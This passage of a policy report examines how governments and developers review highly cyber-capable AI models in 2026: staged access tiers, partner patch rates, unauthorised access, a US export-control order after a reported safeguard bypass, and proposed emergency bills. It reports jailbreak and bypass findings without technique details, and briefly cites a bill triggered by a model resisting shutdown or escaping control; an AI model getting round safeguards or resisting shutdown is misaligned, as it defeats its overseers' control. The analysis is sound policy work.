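OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It wrote that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, cyber defenders and partners in other countries. OpenAI accepted the delay as the quickest way to a broad release while the government prepared the framework the executive order called for.

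On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". CAISI had done more testing, and OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. A White House official disputed the description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July.

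Thirteen days is quick for a process that included testing, meetings and limited use. But outsiders cannot tell which of these persuaded officials, or whether officials would have objected to a launch on 26 June if they had finished testing by then. The preview also did not resolve the model's known vulnerability to jailbreaks. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests, and at launch it still expected to find more.

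### Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted defenders models that refuse fewer security tasks. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, published on 7 May 2026, announced the start of a limited preview of a specialised model. On 10 August, OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers under the name Daybreak and added its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

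Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, removes the outer filters from GPT-5.6 Sol for work such as reviewing code and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse fewer requests and to do better at some specialised tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares them on requests for advanced and risky work, such as combining several exploits or getting around a login:

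| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue adds almost nothing on these requests because Sol's trained refusals remain. OpenAI's decision about whom to admit to Red therefore matters most for security.

OpenAI has tightened access as its models have improved. According to its help page in late November, users with Blue access get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra only when working within an organisation approved for Red access. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they need Red access themselves. Individuals cannot apply for Red access, and organisations need separate approval for the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber.

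OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that could be combined, and Google has issued a fix. OpenAI also reported more than 400 flaws in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system, each of which could give an attacker extra privileges. In August it was still working with the owners to fix them.

### Can defenders fix flaws in time?

The argument for staged access depends on defenders fixing flaws before attackers get a comparable model, partners keeping the model from leaking, and early users noticing problems that tests miss.

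Partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

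Anthropic has not published a total for how many of the partners' flaws have fixes. It does publish figures for open-source software, which it scans itself. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
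| Known to have a patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one almost tripled. Anthropic had found nearly 38,000 candidate flaws, many more than it had reported, because people have to check them before it reports them.

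These figures probably make the repairs look slower than they are. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some of the reports were recent. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, so some may describe flaws that don't exist. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and the dashboard doesn't measure how many do.

Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had reported. The average probably covers only completed patches, which would leave out the slowest cases.

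Outside critics have questioned the records. The security technologist Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without the details. About five months into the project, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the dashboard, which showed 421 patched flaws, with Anthropic's own ledger, which showed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, but anyone could check this discrepancy.

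Companies that own their code can patch flaws faster than volunteers can. Customers of Anthropic's security product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. This is evidence that defenders can make repairs quickly, but it also shows that they can do much of this work without a restricted model.

#### How long the head start lasts

In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tests as the best closed models had 4 to 7 months earlier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats this lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before similar capabilities become available without safeguards.

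That estimate, applied to Mythos Preview, would put an open-weight equivalent between early August and early November 2026. AISI warns against using it this way, because the models it tested had not yet matched the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3 gave mixed evidence in July, when it completed a simulated attack on a company once but could not write the hardest browser exploits. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

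Closed competitors can arrive sooner than open-weight ones. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and released it 13 weeks after Glasswing began. Its safeguards make misuse harder, so it did less to end the head start than an open-weight model would have.

The normal timetable for reporting flaws uses up much of the time before attackers have a comparable model. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. If attackers are four months behind, only flaws that partners find in roughly the first month would reach the 90-day deadline in time, while a seven-month lag would give partners about four months to find flaws. Customers would still need time to install the patches.

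The assumption is therefore strongest for software such as a browser, whose owner can write a patch quickly and send it to users automatically. It is weak for volunteer projects and for equipment that people rarely update. CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three security organisations described defenders as "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. A head start can still be useful even if it leaves many flaws open, because without it attackers would find even fewer of them fixed.

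### Leaks

Mythos Preview reached people outside the programme on its first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on 7 April and had used the model regularly since. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them was a third-party contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

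The group reportedly did not use the model for cybersecurity (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). That restraint limited the harm, but it depended on the group's intentions. A criminal group with the same access could have used the model for two weeks before the story appeared.

Expanding a programme to more partners helps more defenders but makes it harder to keep attackers out, because each partner is another place where a leak could start. If, for illustration, each organisation had an independent 1 per cent chance of letting in an outsider, the chance of at least one leak would be 39 per cent with 50 organisations and 87 per cent with 200 (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87).

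A leaked account is less serious than leaked weights because the developer can close the account. OpenAI checks users' identities and monitors their use, and since 1 September it has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys. These measures make a stolen password less useful, but they would not stop an approved user who meant harm.

Anthropic has also tried giving people the model's results without direct access to the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches. They can't ask it to write an exploit. The list could still help an attacker who stole it before the customer fixed the flaws, but it would cover only that customer's code.

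### What early users reveal

OpenAI wanted the GPT-5.6 preview to show whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their work. A preview tests the second much better than the first. Partners quickly notice when a model refuses a reasonable request, but they are chosen for their trustworthiness and have little reason to attempt serious misuse.

Security researchers told OpenAI that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing their requests, so the company trained the model's successor to refuse far fewer. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that high refusal rates have been a common problem across the leading models. Fixed tests can measure these refusals only if the testers have thought of the requests that defenders make.

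Glasswing showed that finding flaws was no longer the slowest part of the work. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Glasswing also exposed errors in Claude's severity ratings. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. An official who relied on Claude's ratings could have overestimated the danger.

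There is much less evidence that early use catches a false clearance. Suppose a serious problem would appear at one organisation in 100 during a preview. With 20 independent partners, the chance of seeing it at all would be about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18), and lower if the partners were more careful than ordinary customers. A two-week preview without serious problems is therefore little reason to relax the safeguards. Expert testers trying to break the safeguards provide better evidence.

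### Who gets access

The Center for American Progress warns that a government could use a secret selection process to help its friends, for example by giving one American political party a new model before an election while the other has to wait. There is no public evidence of such favouritism, but outsiders could not easily detect it. The criteria for the GPT-5.6 preview were unclear, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June.

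Attackers could use a list of partners to choose whose accounts to steal, which is a reason to withhold the names but not the rules for choosing partners. Anthropic has at least a partial rule, which is to estimate how many people an attack could affect. OpenAI says it considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. These factors are too broad for an applicant to predict a decision. The function-based criteria proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would make government selection easier to check.

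Small firms and other countries may also have to wait. Glasswing's first named partners were mostly large American companies, and organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Even CISA, the American cyber defence agency, reportedly lacked access in April, when the unauthorised group already had it (Tech Brew, 2026).

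Anthropic has responded by widening the programme. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access. In August Anthropic added $35 million in credits for securing open-source projects. Developers can also argue that small firms benefit indirectly when a large supplier fixes software they use, but a Firefox update doesn't help a small hospital secure its own custom software. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need advanced cyber tools, but only about 200 had Mythos access in June.

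Early access can also be a commercial advantage. A security company with a better model may find flaws and build products that its competitors cannot. At first, Glasswing partners could not share their findings, tools or code with outsiders. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic later allowed them to do so. Sharing spreads some of the benefit, but the partners still choose what to share and when.

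A lasting tier preserves this advantage, which a general release would end. Developers also have a financial interest, because they sell access to the restricted models. They can reasonably answer that giving everyone the same access would mean giving it to criminals. The unfairness is easier to justify if competitors that meet the same published conditions can get the same access.

### When anyone can download the weights

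A developer can restrict a model to selected users only until it publishes the weights, because after that it can no longer exclude anyone. It can still offer those users a hosted version before then.

If attackers can download an equally capable open-weight model, releasing a closed model in stages mainly inconveniences its customers. Officials therefore have to consider what other developers are about to release as well as the model they are reviewing.

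The Chinese developer Moonshot tried a different precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training before publishing the weights. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reports that Moonshot announced the change on 24 October and published the weights on 4 November. Moonshot had planned the same 11-day interval for Kimi K3.

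Unlike a refusal, this method is meant to leave the model with less skill for an attacker to unlock. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The older Kimi K3 had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot's precaution cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over that model.

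Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures before the weights were available. He also infers that the new model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, some knowledge of attacks from the original training may remain. Someone with the weights and enough computing power could train the model on the missing material. That would take skill and money, so the precaution may delay some attackers, but Moonshot cannot stop them from trying.

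## Government orders that stop or withdraw a release

A government may be able to order a developer to stop or withdraw a release even if it has not finished its review or disagrees with the developer about the result. Unlike a review's finding, an order is binding. It differs from a licensing requirement because it names one developer, usually takes effect at once, and can come after customers already have the model. EU law explicitly allows the European Commission to restrict a model. Congress has passed no equivalent, so in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern what companies send abroad.

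### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total helping to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) says that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had also approved the release.

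Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The letter required the company, "until further notice", to obtain an individual licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it. The restriction covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. News Times (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

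The letter left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans too.

Anthropic says the order resulted from a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company complied, but called the order a misunderstanding and the bypass narrow. It argued that withdrawing models over such weaknesses would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It also repeated its support for letting the government block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

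Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day, and access returned in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce issues the order, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 14 June | More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts ask the government to lift it |
| 18 June | Four House members from both parties send Lutnick twelve questions |
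| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access, 19 days after the order |

The letter of 26 June also exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and the listed organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick had concluded that appropriate safeguards were in place. He kept the restriction on Fable 5 for four more days.

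By the time Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company had also agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on protocols for future models. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic separately offered the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with staff and computing power to help test them.

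Commerce acted three days after the launch, and the models were offline within hours of the letter. Lifting the order took 18 days.

### Was it a false alarm?

Officials may have overestimated the danger, or they may have judged it correctly and responded too drastically. For the order to be justified on what they could have known on 12 June, all of the following would have to be true:

- The bypass gave users dangerous capabilities that they could not get from other available models.
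- Hostile users were likely to exploit it before Anthropic could fix it.
- A narrower measure, such as a repair while the model stayed online, would not have been enough.
- The harm prevented was greater than the harm to defenders and other customers.

The public evidence is strongest on what the bypass made possible. Anthropic tested less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could identify the same software flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 finding. All eight models Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they cover only the examples in the report. Officials could reasonably have worried that other users would produce something worse with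 the same bypass, since Fable 5's underlying model was as capable as Mythos 5.

Much less is public about who might have exploited the bypass. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. Gizmodo describes reports that officials were already worried that China-connected entities had gained access to Mythos. The government has released no evidence that anyone used the bypass for an attack. Any such evidence would probably have come from intelligence sources and stayed secret.

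Accounts conflict on whether officials tried a narrower measure first. According to Transformer, one official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence of a potential bypass. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the House members' letter, contains their questions about when officials had first raised their concern and whether they had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem. The letter is a good guide to what an outsider would need to know.

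Anthropic eventually fixed the bypass with a new classifier, which a developer can add without taking a model offline, but keeping Fable 5 online would have left the bypass open until the classifier was ready. A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users had fewer safeguards by design. Officials may have been more worried about foreign access to either model than about the bypass. The official quoted by Axios gave another reason, that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security.

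The total harm from the order is also hard to measure. Ordinary customers lost Fable 5 for 19 days, and even the American organisations that Commerce approved lost Mythos 5 for two weeks. Any flaws they would have found in that time stayed unfixed for longer. Nobody can observe what attackers would have done with Fable 5 had it stayed online.

On the public evidence, the order looks like a false alarm about this particular bypass. CAISI, which Commerce relies on for technical assessments, reportedly considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. But the public knows CAISI's view only through Anthropic, which has the most to gain from the conclusion that the order was a false alarm, and secret intelligence could support a different conclusion. The withdrawal of the order does not show whether it was a mistake, because officials would also have lifted it if they believed that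 the repair had removed a real danger.

### Security concern or political dispute

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes the history that made some observers suspicious. Anthropic had refused Pentagon contract terms that allowed any lawful use of its models, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early March, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Several of Trump's technology advisers had also publicly attacked the company.

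Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government's reasons for singling out Anthropic's models were unclear, which encouraged speculation about a political motive. According to the Brennan Center, allies of the administration denied that the Pentagon dispute played any part. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, wrote that he couldn't tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

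Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that a member of Congress asked him about a Wall Street Journal story that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce.

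Another explanation is that officials believed Anthropic's own warnings. The company had described its first Mythos model as too dangerous for general release and had promoted Fable 5 by emphasising its safeguards on the same kind of capability. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually convince a government that it is one.

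Two weeks later, OpenAI received a request before its launch, which suggests that the administration's concern extended beyond Anthropic. Anthropic, however, had received an order with criminal penalties after its own launch. The difference might reflect how the companies responded, since OpenAI agreed to the request and Anthropic had reportedly declined to pause. Officials may also have had a real concern but given Anthropic less benefit of the doubt because they distrusted it. Separating concern from distrust would require internal records, or a case in which officials had the same evidence about a company they liked.

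### The claim of de facto licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the order and the GPT-5.6 request together amount to a licensing system. The order showed that the government could remove a model from the market. OpenAI knew this when officials asked it to restrict GPT-5.6, so its agreement was not fully voluntary. Conner thinks the later "green light" for a general release made government approval a formal practice. He expects future developers to seek the same approval because they know what happened to Anthropic.

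Transformer accepts that the government may need a say over dangerous models but calls this intervention arbitrary because Commerce acted after the release and without agreed thresholds. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a "de facto involuntary licensing" regime in which nobody knows the requirements. Its author thinks even the administration could not say which safeguards it would accept.

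The administration maintains that the system is voluntary. The executive order disclaims mandatory licensing, and a White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission. Officials can also point out that the export-control order rested on a different law, concerned access by foreigners, and did not require other developers to submit their models.

Statements by two officials weaken that defence. When Commerce withdrew the controls, Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the executive order's process. It is hard to call that process voluntary when an official mentions penalties for not taking part.

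Two cases in one month show that a developer of a highly cyber-capable model takes a serious risk by releasing it over officials' objections, though they don't prove that every developer now needs approval. In practice the arrangement has some of the force of a licence but fewer protections for the developer. A licensing law would normally set out who must apply, what standard they must meet and how they can appeal.

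### Legal authority and the courts

Commerce issued the order as an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. The department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security considers the method familiar but this letter's breadth unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

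Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence users in countries of concern.

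Critics question whether either power covers a hosted model:

- **Export:** Customers send requests to Anthropic's servers and receive answers, but never receive the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks it.
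- **Technology:** The statute covers information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. According to Mayer Brown, the letter does not identify such an item. Earlier rules had covered the weights of AI models, whereas this letter covered the models themselves.
- **Scope:** The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but Commerce applied it to people from every country.

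The government has some arguments too. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities give the government a factual basis for fearing foreign military use. It also suggests a narrower reading, in which BIS was trying to control the models' offensive output rather than claiming power over AI models in general.

The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later confirmed there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one for "is informed" letters. That may be true of such letters in general, but it does not answer the members' question about the power to identify emerging technologies.

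A lawsuit by Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, could have resolved some of these disputes. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and sued to overturn the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported the case on 24 June, six days before Commerce withdrew the controls. Legion then dropped the suit, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court did not rule on whether the order was lawful.

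Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), an essay on Executive Order 14409, predicted that courts would immediately block a permitting system with no plausible basis in statute. The Anthropic order is a harder case because Commerce did cite a statute. It also shows the limits of relying on courts, since an order can take a model off the market the day the developer receives it, and officials can lift it before a judge rules. A developer may prefer negotiating to suing if it expects to need the same officials' goodwill for its next model.

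### Why an order cannot recall published weights

The June order worked because every user reached the models through services that Anthropic could switch off. Developers cannot disable copies of published weights that people have already downloaded, so an American order against Moonshot after it published Kimi K3's weights could not have removed those copies, even if Moonshot had been willing to obey.

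An order could still stop a developer under the government's jurisdiction before it publishes the weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can also work after publication if they target the right chokepoints. For example, a government might forbid companies to host the model for customers. That would inconvenience people without powerful computers but do little against a state or a well-funded criminal group. Girnus notes that American attempts to restrict software exports, such as strong encryption in the 1990s, have generally failed.

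Attackers keep their scaffolds even after a government order against a hosted model, as Riegler and colleagues argue, and can use them with a comparable open-weight model if one exists.

### Proposals for a temporary power

Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that another administration might have acted against Anthropic too. He wants Congress to create a temporary power with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Two House bills from July 2026 would create emergency powers of different kinds:

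| | Export-control order, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |
| Grounds | Risk of foreign military intelligence use | Imminent catastrophic risk | A serious incident outside testing |
| Time limit | None | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | None |
| Ways to challenge it | Ordinary lawsuit | Expedited hearing, then federal courts | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, or a federal appeals court within 60 days |

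The FRONTIER Act sets a high threshold for orders to stop or withdraw a release. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), officials would need to find a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. If the danger is that the model helps someone build a cyber weapon, that help must not be otherwise publicly available. Officials could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. They would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to allow this.

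Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. The Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing. A final order would need a written finding, and officials could renew it only with a new written finding.

An 18-day provisional order against Fable 5 would have been within the time limit under these rules. But Anthropic could have presented its evidence at the hearing that other models matched what the bypass produced, and Commerce would have had to answer it. The bill would also make this power the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could perhaps still use export controls by citing foreign espionage instead.

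The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would not have covered the Fable 5 case. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) describes a power to slow or shut down systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the bill itself (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) would let Homeland Security act only after an incident, such as a model resisting shutdown, escaping its operator's control, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. A high score on a cyber range or a report of a jailbreak would not be enough.

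The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it is unclear whether it would cover a model that attacks real companies from inside a cyber test. The power to issue orders would not expire. An order would stay in force while officials consider a petition, and the petition would fail if they didn't reply within five days. However, orders would have to be proportionate to the incident, and officials would have to report each one to Congress.

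Members introduced both bills on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed that bill still waiting in two House committees on 9 September.

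## Speed and reliability compared

The seven review methods are used to answer different questions, and public information about their speed is incomplete. "Unknown" in the table means no figure is public.

| Method | Question it answers | Time to a finding | Time to a decision | More likely error | Can outsiders check it? | Does it work for open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | Which cyber skills does the model have? | At most 7 days (Kimi K3) | Unknown | False clearance | Partly: they can rerun public tests | Yes |
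| Simulated networks | Can it carry out a whole attack? | 4 days (GPT-6.2 Astra), on a range that took 5 months to build | Unknown | False alarm if it succeeds, false clearance if it fails | Partly: UK AISI publishes scores and known flaws | Yes |
| Safeguard tests | What can users get despite the safeguards? | 6 hours of expert work (GPT-5.5) | Unknown | False clearance | Rarely: testers keep jailbreaks secret | Barely: users can remove refusals |
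| Developer's evidence and outside assessors | Does the evidence support the developer's conclusion? | 4 weeks, plus 9 to publication (METR, not a cyber review) | 25 days from first warning to final rating (OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra) | False clearance | Partly: developers redact reports | Yes, if the developer cooperates |
| Early government access | Is the model above the classified threshold? | Unknown; the order allows up to 30 days of access | Unknown | Unknown | No | Only before publication |
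| Staged release | What happens when selected users get the model? | Unknown | 13 days from preview to general release (GPT-5.6) | False clearance | Barely: selection rules are vague | Only before publication |
| Orders | Should the model be unavailable now? | Unknown | 3 days after launch to impose, 18 more to lift (Fable 5) | False alarm | Barely: the government's evidence is secret | Only before publication |

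Each of these times comes from a single case and is not an average. The times also measure different things. The seven days for Kimi K3 run from its hosted launch to the published assessment, so they include any wait for access and the time the agencies spent writing. The six hours for GPT-5.5 include only the time spent developing a jailbreak. The errors column is a judgement based on each method's known weaknesses, because nobody has measured how often the methods go wrong.

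Faster tests would not necessarily bring faster decisions. UK AISI often found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours, but the model's restricted preview still lasted 13 days. Officials have not said how much of that time, or of the 18 days before they lifted the Fable 5 order, was spent on testing. Officials had no release decision to make on Kimi K3, because neither agency had the power to stop Moonshot from publishing the weights.

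### The argument for a longer review

The argument for a longer review than the executive order's 30 days has three premises:

1. With more time, reviewers get closer to a model's best performance.
2. Knowing that performance more accurately changes what officials or developers decide.
3. The harm that the changed decisions prevent is greater than the cost of waiting.

In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, their colleague Theo Bearman argues that agencies should be able to use the full 30 days, because outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time AI companies gave them. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent also supports the premise that time affects how well evaluators perform, since further analysis overturned the team's first judgement about two flaws.

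A longer review reduces only some errors. It allows more attempts and better tools, but it doesn't provide a realistic network with active defenders unless someone has already built one. Each doubling of the token budget also adds about the same number of percentage points, so each additional token adds less. Extending a review from 30 to 90 days would triple the longest single attempt that fits into it, which is about 1.6 doublings. A model that gains 5.4 points per doubling would therefore gain about 8.5 points. This assumes that the model keeps improving over an attempt lasting weeks, but the median successful runs on Zero Energy took less than two days.

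Reviewers may also be able to use the existing time better. AISI's optstop tool avoids running more attempts on results that are already stable. Bearman suggests that qualified outside evaluators share the work, since government testers alone may not keep up with the number of new models. Several teams could then look for different weaknesses during the same 30 days.

A more accurate finding has little value if nobody acts on it. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* argues that the success of the government's benchmark depends partly on what happens after it reveals a serious risk. The order does not specify this, an omission Thickstun objected to. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence after the joint assessment of the model.

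More evidence can lead to a firmer decision, as it did when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical". But OpenAI could act on its own finding, while a government reviewer may be unable to act on what it finds. Bearman wants the government's framework to specify how developers must respond to findings before they pass a model on to others.

The premise about harm and cost can be written as an inequality. Waiting d more days is worthwhile if

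q × H > c × d,

where q is the probability that the extra days prevent a wrong decision to release, H is the harm that would have followed, and c is the average cost of a day's delay. The value of q can be small even for a very dangerous model. If reviewers would recognise the danger in the first week, another two months of testing adds little.

No public source gives reliable values for q, H or c. The objection to the premise is that c includes harm to security as well as lost sales, because defenders also have to wait for the model. Mozilla's results with Mythos Preview suggest that a month without a better model can leave many flaws undiscovered. Bearman answers that the government should use the model for defence during the review. That would reduce the harm to systems that officials can examine, but not to other systems.

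### How much changes during 30 or 90 days

The length of task that the best models can complete has been growing quickly. If it doubles every D days, then in d days it grows by

2^(d/D) − 1.

The table applies this formula to AISI's two estimates of the doubling time, using an average month of 30.4 days. It also compares each wait with the 4 to 7 months by which leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones.

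| Length of wait | Growth if doubling takes 4.7 months | Growth if doubling takes 8 months | Share of the open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 16% | 9% | 14–25% |
| 90 days | 55% | 29% | 42–74% |

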